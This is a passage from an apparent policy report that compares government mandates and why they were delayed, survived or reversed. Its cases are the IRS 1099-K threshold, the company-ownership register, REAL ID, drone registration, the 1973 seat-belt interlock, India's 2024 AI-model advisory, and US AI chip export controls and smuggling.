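The law didn't change who owed tax, so the extra revenue had to come from sellers paying tax they already owed once they knew the IRS could see their sales. When it first postponed the rule, the IRS (2022) still called the change "hugely important", because people comply more when someone else reports their income. That is the agency's own judgement, and the revenue estimates also assume it. The $600 rule never took effect, so nobody could measure how much it would have raised.

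The IRS can also verify less from a platform's report on a casual seller than from an employer's report on a worker. Suppose someone buys a sofa for $1,500 and later sells it through an app for $700. She owes no tax on the sale because she made a loss, but the platform has to report the $700. The report shows what she received but not what she paid, so if the $700 isn't on her return, the IRS can't tell from the report whether she is hiding income.

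The platform also has to know what each payment was for. The law covered only payments for goods and services, so a friend's share of a restaurant bill didn't count, even if it went through the same app.

### Three postponements

The IRS delayed the $600 threshold three times. The table shows the threshold in the 2021 law and the one the agency announced for each year.

| Year of payments | Threshold in the 2021 law | Threshold announced by the IRS |
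|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $600 | $20,000 and 200 transactions |
| 2023 | $600 | $20,000 and 200 transactions |
| 2024 | $600 | $5,000 |
| 2025 | $600 | $2,500 |
| 2026 | $600 | $600 |

The IRS first delayed the rule on 23 December 2022, about a week before the end of the first year it covered. The agency said it had heard concerns about the timetable and wanted to give taxpayers more time to understand the requirements. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, had also told Congress that matching the new forms with tax returns could add to the IRS's backlog of letters and unprocessed returns, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS delays Form 1099-K $600 reporting threshold*.

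By the following autumn, the IRS had raised its forecast from 16 million forms to 44 million. Brady (2023) of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which campaigns for lower taxes, reported the increase in *New IRS Data Still Vastly Underestimates the Increasing 1099-K Burden on Taxpayers* and pointed out that the agency hadn't revised its estimate of what the forms would cost taxpayers.

The IRS (2023) announced the second delay in November 2023. It said many of the 44 million forms would go to people who didn't expect one and might not owe any tax. It also wanted to change the main income tax return to make these payments easier to report, but more than 150 million taxpayers use that return and changing it takes time. The agency's commissioner, Danny Werfel, said that after months of consultation, it was clear the IRS needed more time to put the rule into effect.

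A third notice, in November 2024, set out the gradual reduction to $600 shown in the table. The IRS (2024) also waived some of that year's penalties for platforms that failed to withhold tax as required by law.

Each announcement came in the last six weeks of a year it covered, so platforms and sellers spent most of 2022 and 2023 facing a $600 rule that the IRS then didn't apply.

The number of forms also looks large compared with the revenue at stake. In 2024, the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that restoring the old threshold would cost $10.0 billion over ten years, or about $1 billion a year. That is about $23 for each of the 44 million forms. The figure per additional form would be somewhat higher, since platforms would have sent some of the 44 million under the old threshold anyway. Even so, the IRS couldn't spend much time on each seller without using up the added revenue.

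### Restoring the old threshold

By then, politicians in both parties wanted a higher threshold than $600. Dan Kildee, a House Democrat, proposed $5,000, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Congress Must Act to Rein in the IRS*. He offered this as an amendment to a Republican bill that would have restored the old threshold, but withdrew it for lack of Republican support. Senators Cassidy, a Republican, and Hassan, a Democrat, introduced another bill in April 2025 to change the exception for small payments (Cassidy and Hassan, 2025).

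Republicans, who now controlled both Congress and the presidency, went further and restored the threshold of $20,000 and 200 transactions in their large tax law of July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The change was retroactive (IRS, 2025), so legally the lower threshold had never applied.

Opponents used the postponements as an argument against the rule. The House Ways and Means Committee's *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Eliminates Democrats’ Onerous IRS Reporting Requirement* (2025) quotes its chairman, Jason Smith, who called the postponements illegal and a "tacit acknowledgement" that the rule was a serious problem. He also said that more than 90 percent of the tax burden would fall on people earning less than $200,000. Most of this would have been tax they already owed, but the form was an unwelcome surprise for casual sellers who owed nothing.

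All three postponements happened under President Biden, who had signed the rule into law, so the change of administration can't explain them. Congress's decision to return to $20,000 instead of choosing something like Kildee's $5,000 is partly explained by that change.

Lack of capacity at the IRS explains part of the delay. The agency had to change the tax return form, and accountants expected a backlog. The National Taxpayers Union's *Taxpayers Aren’t Ready for the Coming 1099-K Deluge* (2023) also described the IRS as seemingly unprepared for so much information, although the group opposed the rule for other reasons too. But the IRS's public explanations were mostly about taxpayers, and more IRS staff wouldn't have helped the sofa seller understand why she had received a form.

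Card reporting suggests that third-party reporting itself wasn't the problem. Banks reported shops' card sales to the same agency on the same form, with no minimum, and neither the 2021 law nor the Republican proposal of 2024 changed that requirement. Shop owners who take cards know they run a business and usually keep accounts. The $600 rule reached millions of people who didn't think they were running a business, and the government hadn't prepared them for it.

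Better preparation might have saved a $5,000 threshold, which had support among Democrats, but it is less likely to have saved the $600 one. The same Republican law raised the threshold for reporting payments to contractors from $600 to $2,000. Businesses had known the $600 rule for decades, so neither surprise nor poor preparation can explain that change. Republicans wanted less paperwork and expected the higher threshold to eliminate more than a third of the forms reporting these payments.

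### A register of company owners

The Corporate Transparency Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill that Congress passed over President Trump's veto. The act required companies to name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. Criminals can use a company to hold money or property without putting their own names on it, and in 2022 the Treasury described the lack of timely information about owners as a key weakness in the country's defences against money laundering.

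The act also had Republican supporters. Marco Rubio, then a senator and later Trump's Secretary of State, praised it as a major law against corruption and money laundering, according to Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed*.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau with a few hundred employees, was responsible for running the register. The rule covered tens of millions of companies, and most of the American ones were small businesses. Companies that existed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to file. Those formed during 2024 had 90 days, and those formed later had 30 days.

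FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) gives the agency's earlier estimate that initial ownership reports would cost companies $21.7 billion in the first year and $3.3 billion a year after that. Updates would cost another $1 billion to $2.3 billion a year. A company with a simple structure would need about 90 minutes for its first report, including 40 minutes to read the form and understand the requirement, twice as long as filling it out. A company with a complex structure would need almost 11 hours, including five to understand the requirement.

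Unlike the IRS, FinCEN got its information from the companies themselves. A company certified that its report was true and attached an image of an identity document for each owner. In principle, FinCEN could find companies that hadn't filed by comparing its database with the states' lists of registered companies. It would have had much more trouble detecting a company that filed on time but named a friend of the real owner. A register of AI developers that relied on their own declarations would be open to similar abuse. Banks offered a partial check on FinCEN's data, because they have to ask many companies that open accounts to name their owners.

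FinCEN later estimated from 2024 data that companies had already incurred about 40 percent of the expected first-year costs. This suggests that many companies hadn't yet reported, although the share that had may differ from 40 percent because reporting costs far more for a complex company than for a simple one. The estimate doesn't show how many companies meant to evade the rule. Some owners may never have heard of it, and others may have been waiting for the January deadline or for the courts to rule.

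### Court orders and the end of enforcement

A federal court in Alabama held the act unconstitutional in 2024, but its order protected only the companies and people who had sued. On 3 December 2024, a judge in Texas blocked the act nationwide, four weeks before the main deadline. The Supreme Court lifted that order on 23 January 2025, but by then another Texas judge had suspended the reporting rule nationwide, so companies still didn't have to file. He lifted his order on 18 February, and FinCEN then gave most companies until 21 March to file.

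Twelve days after the last nationwide order ended, the Treasury announced it wouldn't enforce the act against American citizens or companies. An interim rule of 26 March exempted every company formed in the United States. Companies formed abroad still had to report if they registered to do business in an American state, but no longer had to name American owners. FinCEN expected an average of 11,667 companies a year to file initial reports under the new rule.

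The courts delayed the mandate but didn't force the Treasury to abandon it. In December 2025, a federal appeals court reversed the Alabama decision, rejecting arguments that Congress lacked the power to pass the act and that the act violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, according to the National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear two challenges by small-business groups, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*.

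### Why the Treasury exempted American companies

FinCEN said in its interim rule that the new administration had led to a "reassessment" of the balance between the usefulness of the information and the burden on business. The rule's cost figures came from the original 2022 regulation, which FinCEN issued under a different administration, when it thought the reports were worth collecting. The agency also acknowledged that it hadn't been able to do the analysis needed to value the information, so it had little new evidence that the reports were useless.

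The requirements did burden small businesses, and opponents had said so well before the first filings. Many who commented on the draft rule called the requirements excessively onerous. The court orders then added to the confusion, as the deadline kept changing for owners who had just learned of it. These complaints gave the new administration a reason to act, but the previous one had heard the same complaints about cost and kept the rule.

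There is much less evidence that FinCEN gave up because it couldn't process or check the reports. FinCEN is a small bureau that would have struggled to police tens of millions of companies, and its reliance on companies to declare their own owners was a serious weakness. But the Treasury didn't give these problems as a reason for the exemption. It ended enforcement against American companies before anyone could see how well FinCEN would police them.

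The exemption created a new way around the rule. Companies formed in the United States don't have to report even if foreigners ultimately own them, according to Mondaq. A foreign owner who wants to stay off the register can therefore form a company in the United States instead of registering one from abroad. Yet FinCEN justified the exemption partly by the greater risk of money laundering through foreign companies.

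### The position at the end of 2026

The Treasury made the exemption permanent in a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this "a victory for common sense and American small businesses", according to the National Law Review's *2026 Updates to Corporate Transparency Act* (2026). FinCEN announced that it would delete the information Americans had reported.

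On 27 October, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon to overturn the final rule. They argue that the Treasury exceeded its powers by exempting 99.9 percent of the entities the act covers, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). Law enforcement organisations and some members of Congress from both parties have also said that the rule subverts what Congress intended. In late November, Dickinson Wright thought Congress was unlikely to amend the act before the congressional term ended in January 2027.

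Congress never repealed the Corporate Transparency Act. The Act allowed the Treasury to exempt whole classes of companies if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed that reporting wouldn't serve the public interest or be highly useful against crime. The main question in the Oregon case is whether that power covers nearly every company. The IRS, by contrast, had only postponed the $600 threshold, and Congress had to pass a law to remove it. A mandate that an administration can remove by regulation is more vulnerable to a change of government, but a later administration can also restore it. The federal government acknowledged this when it asked the Supreme Court not to hear one of the challenges.

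Deleting the records would make that harder, as it did in Canada. The states argue that deleting them would break federal record-keeping rules and could deprive investigators of useful information, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

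## REAL ID, drone registration and the seat-belt interlock

The Treasury gave up on its register of American company owners within months of the main deadline. REAL ID, a federal standard for identity cards, survived despite reaching airports 17 years late, as did a register of hobby drones that local police could hardly use. But Congress ended the 1973 seat-belt interlock rule after about 14 months, even though regulators could easily check that manufacturers obeyed it.

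### REAL ID and the states that refused it

The 9/11 Commission recommended federal standards for identity documents such as driver's licences, which the states issue. In 2005 Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which set minimum standards for how states check applicants and protect cards against forgery. The act left states free not to comply, but it barred federal agencies from accepting cards that didn't meet the standards for certain purposes, mainly boarding commercial flights and entering nuclear power plants or secure federal buildings.

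Several states, including Maine and Montana in 2007, passed laws refusing to take part in REAL ID because of its cost and the risks to privacy. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) oversaw the standard but had no licensing offices, so it needed the states to check applicants and make the cards. Its main sanction was to reject a state's licences at airports, which would punish passengers for their legislature's decision.

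The 2008 regulations from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set separate deadlines for states and individual cardholders, according to *Minimum Standards for Driver's Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable by Federal Agencies* (2025) from the Transportation Security Administration, the DHS agency that screens air passengers. DHS began rejecting cards from noncompliant states in 2013, and airports were the last place it did so, starting in 2018. By 2025, all 50 states were issuing compliant cards, including those that had once refused, according to *The REAL ID Deadline Is Here, 17 Years Late* on the travel blog One Mile at a Time.

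Rejecting a state's cards, like threatening to withhold highway money over the 55 mph limit, led states to change their official rules. But once a state offered compliant cards, the federal government no longer needed its help to enforce the standard. States had measured their own drivers' speeds, whereas TSA officers already looked at every passenger's identification. The federal government could therefore enforce REAL ID at airport checkpoints instead of against dozens of state governments.

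### The airport deadline

States could still issue ordinary licences, and many people kept the ones they had. In January 2024, about 162 million cards, or 56 percent of those in circulation, met the REAL ID standard, but the share was below 40 percent in 22 states. The national share was growing by only 0.56 percent a month. At that rate, full compliance would have taken until about 2032.

DHS had repeatedly postponed the deadline for cardholders, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic and most recently from May 2023 to May 2025. Each postponement had made the next deadline harder to meet because, as TSA acknowledged, people had learned to expect another extension and so felt no urgency about getting a new card.

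Sudden enforcement could also cause passengers with old licences to miss their flights and create long checkpoint queues, which could distract officers and become a target for terrorists. A last-minute rush for new cards could overwhelm state licensing offices. In January 2025, TSA therefore told federal agencies to start enforcing the standard in May but let them phase in the consequences until 5 May 2027. An agency could begin with warnings, for example, or turn people away only after several attempts. TSA wrote that this flexibility could also reduce "potential public backlash" against security staff.

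Shortly before airport enforcement began on 7 May 2025, 81 percent of travellers at checkpoints had acceptable identification, according to Biometric Update's *TSA begins REAL ID full enforcement on May 7*. This was higher than the 61 percent of state cards that TSA expected to comply by then, partly because passports also count. Rates for state cards varied widely. CNN (2025) reported that officials put Alabama at 33 percent and North Carolina at 52 percent, while TSA (2025) put Wyoming at 100 percent.

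For the first nine months, travellers without an acceptable card could still fly after extra screening and a warning, according to WHYY's *U.S. air travelers without REAL IDs will be charged a $45 fee*. The $45 fee took effect on 1 February 2026. By then, TSA put the share of passengers with acceptable identification at 94 percent, Secret NYC (2026) reported. The fee pays for ConfirmID, a service in which TSA tries to verify the traveller's identity by other means, and covers ten days of travel, according to FOX 4's *TSA launches $45 identity verification fee for travelers without REAL ID* (2026). TSA doesn't guarantee that it will succeed, and a traveller who has no acceptable card and declines to pay may miss the flight, according to Houston Airports' *No acceptable ID?* (2026).

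REAL ID's capacity gap at airports was mainly the lack of a penalty that TSA could impose on almost a fifth of passengers without disrupting air travel. Detection was easy, because an officer could see at once whether a card complied. The $45 ConfirmID fee provided such a penalty. Under the deterrence model, someone who flies once every few years may prefer paying the fee to visiting a licensing office, while a frequent flyer would soon save money by getting a compliant card. The fee is a weaker deterrent than refusing to let people board, but a stronger one than accepting any state licence, as TSA had done for years. Agencies have to stop accepting non-compliant cards by May 2027, but ConfirmID doesn't rely on the card, so TSA may be able to keep offering it.

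The claim about capacity gaps fits this history poorly. States organised against REAL ID in 2007, before anyone had a chance to evade it, and their opposition led to delay instead of repeal. EPIC, a privacy group, was still objecting the day before airport enforcement began. A change of party didn't end the mandate either. The Biden administration issued the plan for phased enforcement in its last week, and the Trump administration began enforcement on schedule.

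Postponement probably helped REAL ID survive, because it spared DHS a confrontation with the states and millions of passengers that it might have lost. States kept issuing compliant cards during the delays, so fewer people stood to lose from enforcement each year, whereas platforms didn't have to send any extra forms while the IRS delayed the $600 threshold. But the REAL ID delays also postponed whatever security the standard provides, and most people who still had noncompliant cards didn't take the deadline seriously until TSA started enforcing it.

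### A register of hobby drones

In late 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected Americans to buy 1.6 million small drones for recreation that year, about half of them in the last three months. Many buyers would know nothing about the rules for using airspace. Reports of potentially unsafe drone flights had more than doubled since February, according to the FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015). The rule required owners to register any drone weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds (250 grams to 25 kilograms) before flying it outdoors.

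For hobbyists, this meant entering a name, postal address and email address on a website and paying $5, which covered all their drones for three years. They then had to mark each drone with their registration number. The FAA wanted to trace owners after an incident and planned to use registration to teach them the safety rules. It put the rule into force within a week of publication, without publishing a draft for comment.

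About 760,000 drone hobbyists had registered by May 2017, according to *That Won't Fly*, by the law firm Kelley Drye. That was a large number for a rule the FAA could hardly enforce against someone flying in a back garden, though the penalties for not registering included up to three years in prison. The count doesn't give a compliance rate because nobody knew how many people owned drones, and sales figures don't show this, since one person may own several.

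John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington who represented himself in court, argued that the FAA had no power to make him register. In 2012, Congress had prohibited the agency from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", which covered drones that people flew for fun within sight. A federal appeals court agreed in May 2017 and struck down the rule for hobbyists. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," wrote Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (2017). He accepted that registration might well improve safety to some degree, but said that only Congress could change the law.

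Congress restored the rule later that year in a defence law, as Merrick Garland noted in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), a ruling on another of Taylor's challenges. In the meantime, the FAA still required registration from hobbyists outside the 2012 exemption, such as those who didn't follow a hobby organisation's safety guidelines. The reversal therefore had a legal cause, unrelated to weak enforcement, and ended when Congress removed that cause.

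### Finding the owner of a drone in flight

A registration number on a drone is of little use while the drone is in the air. In January 2021, the FAA issued a further rule requiring most drones to carry remote identification, which broadcasts the drone's identity and location by radio. Built-in equipment also broadcasts the operator's location, which can help police find them, while a separate module attached to an older drone broadcasts the takeoff point instead. Operators had to comply by September 2023, but the FAA said it might not penalise violations for the first six months because many people would find the deadline difficult or impossible to meet.

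Police gained little from this at first. GAO's *Drones* (2024) describes how an officer who picked up a drone's identification number had to ask an FAA liaison agent to look up the owner. In January 2024, the whole country had 25 such agents, who also helped investigate drug smuggling by air. Americans had an estimated 2.4 million drones at the end of 2022, or nearly 100,000 for each agent. The agents typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said relying on an agent would significantly delay their response.

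The local police forces in GAO's sample, which was too small to represent police nationwide, knew little about remote identification or how to use it. FAA confirmed that it couldn't answer police requests in real time. It was building a system that would let police query the register through an app from DHS, but neither agency had a plan or timetable for finishing its part. FAA hadn't begun testing its system because there was no app to connect to it. It was also giving about 6,000 of its own inspectors and technicians access to the register, but hadn't yet told them how to use it or told police that they could ask these staff for information.

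The gap was partly legal. Until September 2023, FAA's privacy notice for the register generally let it share owners' details with police only in connection with FAA's own enforcement. FAA then changed the notice to allow routine sharing for other possible violations of law, which is one of the most obvious uses of the data. By then it had run the register for almost eight years, apart from the interruption by the court.

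Congress ordered the register restored without giving reasons, so the best clues to why it kept support are in its design. Registering was cheap and quick, and a hobbyist with ten drones had to do it only once, whereas a Canadian with ten rifles had needed ten certificates. The register also served one of its purposes without enforcement, because the FAA could give new owners the safety rules when they registered. Near misses with aircraft and interference with firefighting also gave people outside the hobby a reason to want some control over drones.

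Opponents did have a grievance and a venue, two of the conditions for backlash in Patashnik's account. The Heritage Foundation's *Federal Drone Registry Declared Unlawful* called the 2017 ruling a victory for the rule of law but stressed that Congress could rewrite the statute. Once Congress did, the legal objection no longer applied. Weak enforcement didn't set off the rest of the causal chain, probably because owners who registered lost so little by it that they had little reason to resent those who didn't register.

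### The car that wouldn't start

Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new cars, wanted air bags or automatic belts, which protect people without any action on their part. When technical and political problems delayed these, NHTSA tried to make people buckle up. From 1972, new cars without automatic protection had to have a buzzer and a flashing light, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). Drivers defeated this reminder by tying a knot in the belt or fastening it behind the seat.

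NHTSA then required an ignition interlock in these cars from 15 August 1973. The car would start only if the driver and any front-seat passenger had sat down and then fastened their belts or at least pulled them out. An inspector could easily check whether a manufacturer had complied by sitting in a new car, leaving the belt alone and turning the key.

The interlock worked well at first. The table shows belt use in three studies that the Transportation Research Board describes. Two measured it as a share of drivers, and the rental study measured it as a share of trips.

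| Study | No reminder | Buzzer and light | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cars (1973) | 23% | 49–51% | 56% |
| Roadside counts in six urban areas (1975) | 23% | 25–28% | 59% |
| Counts in 19 cities (1976) | n/a | 28% | 67% |

The buzzer doubled belt use in rental cars but made little difference in the roadside counts, probably because people tamper less with cars they don't own. The rental study, the only test of the interlock that the board could find from before the mandate, was therefore a poor guide to how owners would respond, though about a third of its drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

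Many owners disconnected the interlock, and belt use in cars that had it fell as they learned how. In some models, they only had to unplug a connector, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly wrote in a column at the time that 41 percent of drivers of 1974 models had found ways around the interlock, and that she was one of them. She attributed the figure to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, but it is also the share of drivers not wearing belts in the six-area study, so it may not be the share who disconnected the interlock. Some drivers could have fastened the belt to start the car and then taken it off, while others could have disconnected the interlock and still worn their belts.

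Drivers who left the interlock connected also had complaints. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting, and people had to buckle up just to let the engine idle or move the car a few metres. The button for bypassing a faulty system sometimes failed. Manufacturers had received only about six months' notice to install the device.

After many complaints, Congress ended the mandate in October 1974. It also barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks, or buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds, and did not relax these restrictions until 2012. The short reminder that replaced the interlock had almost no effect. In a study of rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of drivers with the reminder wore seat belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those without it.

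The best explanation for the repeal is that the interlock inconvenienced millions of people every time they drove, before most of them were convinced that belts were worth wearing. Neither party politics nor a legal defect explains it, since Democrats controlled Congress both when the mandate began and when it ended, and no court had struck the rule down.

### Manufacturers complied, but drivers objected

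The interlock shows that a mandate can provoke backlash and reversal even when the regulator has the capacity to enforce it. NHTSA could verify everything the rule required of manufacturers. After the repeal, it told Senator Thomas Eagleton in a letter that its rules had covered only factory installation and had never governed disconnection. NHTSA therefore had no duty to catch drivers who unplugged the device.

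Someone defending the claim could reply that the real aim was to get people to wear belts, which nobody could check inside millions of cars. Evasion did make the interlock less useful and may have left it with fewer defenders. But if Congress had mainly been worried about evasion, it could have asked for a device that was harder to disconnect. Instead, it banned interlock mandates and long buzzers, the features that people found intrusive. Schlafly's column shows that being able to evade the rule didn't satisfy its opponents either, since drivers who had disconnected the interlock could still resent the government for requiring it.

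State laws that required people to wear seat belts lasted much longer, although they were harder to enforce. New York passed the first in 1984, and by 1992, 42 states had one. Belt use rose from 14 to 62 percent over the same period. In 2002, police in most states could fine someone for not wearing a belt only if they had stopped the car for another reason. Belt use in those states and New Hampshire, which had no belt law for adults, was still 69 percent, compared with 80 percent in states where police could stop a car just because someone wasn't wearing a belt.

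Belts had become more comfortable by then, and their benefits were better known, so weak enforcement may have had little to do with why these laws lasted. The laws also had powerful supporters from the start. In 1984, the federal government offered to drop its requirement for air bags or automatic belts if states covering two-thirds of the population passed suitable belt laws, and the car industry responded by lobbying states heavily to pass them.

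## Approval of AI models in India and export licences for AI chips

Congress took about 14 months to end the seat-belt interlock. In March 2024, India's government withdrew a permission requirement for AI models after two weeks. The United States abandoned a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Smugglers had been evading older American controls on chip exports to China for years, but in late 2026, evidence of weak enforcement led politicians in both parties to demand stricter controls rather than repeal.

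### Two weeks of permission in India

The Indian episode began as a general election approached, when someone asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. The minister of state for information technology called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and said it broke Indian law.

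On 1 March 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to warn users that the output might be wrong, and to report within 15 days on what they had done to comply.

It was unclear whether companies had to obey the advisory. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that advisories aren't binding under Indian law, but this one threatened penalties under the Information Technology Act. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, thought the advisory might be challenged in court because the rules behind it didn't explicitly cover AI models. The advisory therefore worked as a mandate only if companies believed the threat of penalties.

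Companies also couldn't tell what they were supposed to do. The ministry hadn't defined "under-tested" or "Indian Internet", and it was unclear which businesses counted as platforms. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) notes that questions also remained about how the approval process would work.

Start-ups warned that the requirement could put them out of business and favour large companies that could afford to comply. Critics called it a new "licence raj", after the system of permits that had restricted Indian industry for decades. The minister then posted on X that start-ups wouldn't need permission. The advisory didn't distinguish between companies by size, so his posts added to the confusion.

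On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that required neither permission nor status reports. Companies could now release an unreliable model if they labelled its output as possibly wrong. The ministry kept its ban on using AI to threaten the electoral process and extended the threat of prosecution to users as well as platforms.

Industry anger is the best explanation for this reversal. The ministry dropped the requirement that companies had attacked and kept the rules about elections, one of its main concerns from the start. It could also retreat easily, because withdrawing an advisory doesn't take a vote in parliament. Evasion can't explain the reversal, because the first status reports were only just falling due. Doubts about the advisory's legal force probably weren't decisive either, since its replacement relied on the same laws and threatened more people.

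The lack of an approval procedure probably made the anger worse. When companies need permission before they can act, a shortage of officials hurts those that obey by making them wait, whereas the shortage of agents during Prohibition helped people who broke the law. A published procedure with deadlines might have reassured some start-ups, though not critics who objected to licensing in principle. Labelling avoided the delay, since companies could add a warning without waiting for an official.

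### The AI Diffusion Rule

The American controls on AI chips had a clearer legal basis and an established agency to run them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive goods and investigates violations. It was already restricting sales of the most powerful AI chips to China when it issued a much broader rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration.

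The AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and divided countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, could receive unlimited numbers of chips under an exception to the licence requirement.
- For about two dozen countries, including China and others under American arms embargoes, BIS would normally refuse a licence.
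- All other countries could receive chips up to a national quota.

BIS measures chips' computing power in total processing performance (TPP). The standard quota per country was 790 million TPP (Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025), or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A country could get up to twice that by making security commitments to the United States. A single customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large data-centre operators could apply for one authorisation to build in many countries, but American and some allied companies that received it had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes both schemes.

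The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training and that are needed to run it. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls On Export, Reexport And Transfer* (2025) explains that exporting the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse outside the allied countries. Published weights were exempt. This part of the rule would have been especially hard to enforce, because a company can send weights abroad as computer files without passing through customs.

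Some large American technology companies said the rule would hurt their business without making the country safer, while other AI companies supported it, according to the law firm Steptoe.

### Why the Commerce Department withdrew it

The new administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives three reasons: the requirements would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new regulation, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, also called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

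Enforceability was not among the reasons. Kessler told his officials not to enforce the rule, but he didn't say they would have been unable to. They might well have struggled to track national quotas and files of model weights, but this was never tested. When BIS formally rescinded the rule 18 months later, it noted that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

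The change of administration best explains the timing, and the expected harm to American companies and friendly governments explains much of the opposition. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the announcement coincided with President Trump's trip to the Middle East, where several American companies were looking for AI deals.

BIS rescinded the rule before anyone had a chance to evade it, but kept its older restrictions on chip sales to China, which smugglers were already evading. On the day it announced the rescission, it also warned exporters about supplying data centres that train AI models for Chinese companies, and issued guidance to help them spot buyers who might divert chips.

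### The agency and its workload

BIS had fewer than 200 special agents in late 2026, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Atlantic. Two former officials said that three or four agents at a time had been guarding the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department acknowledged temporarily assigning agents to him, citing threats. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees, including semiconductor experts, had left in 18 months.

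In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle (Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*). The administration wanted to raise BIS's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million in 2027. It requested $450 million for BIS as a whole, a 91.5 percent increase, which implies an existing budget of about $235 million. The money would pay for 290 more agents and increase the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*.

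Those officers make most of the visits to foreign buyers to check that goods are where they should be. In the 2025 financial year, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, covering all kinds of controlled goods (Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*). Penalties for violators also rose, from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. Kessler said that too many businesses had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business", which is how organised liquor sellers treated their fines during Prohibition.

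The agency's problems also delay companies that apply for licences. BIS policy is to decide within 90 days, but some applications have waited for more than a year. In an August 2026 survey of 31 American companies that sell to China, nearly all reported delays, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). One current and two former employees said that Kessler was screening every application himself for fear of making a wrong decision. If so, more agents would do little to shorten the queue.

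### How many chips reach China

The amount of smuggling is uncertain because successful smugglers leave few records. Epoch AI, a research group, found evidence in indictments and news reports that smugglers had diverted chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimated a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI says the documented chips alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. On that basis, the median implies that smuggled chips provided roughly a third of China's total.

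Other evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is unusually large. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China. SemiAnalysis didn't publish the number or types of chips, but there could be up to 1.5 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

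Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that a security firm found 32 restricted chips in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. An Nvidia spokesperson responded that chip diversion amounted to less than half of one percent in recent court cases and called it "a drop in the bucket". Court cases include only detected smuggling, so they are a poor guide to the total. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

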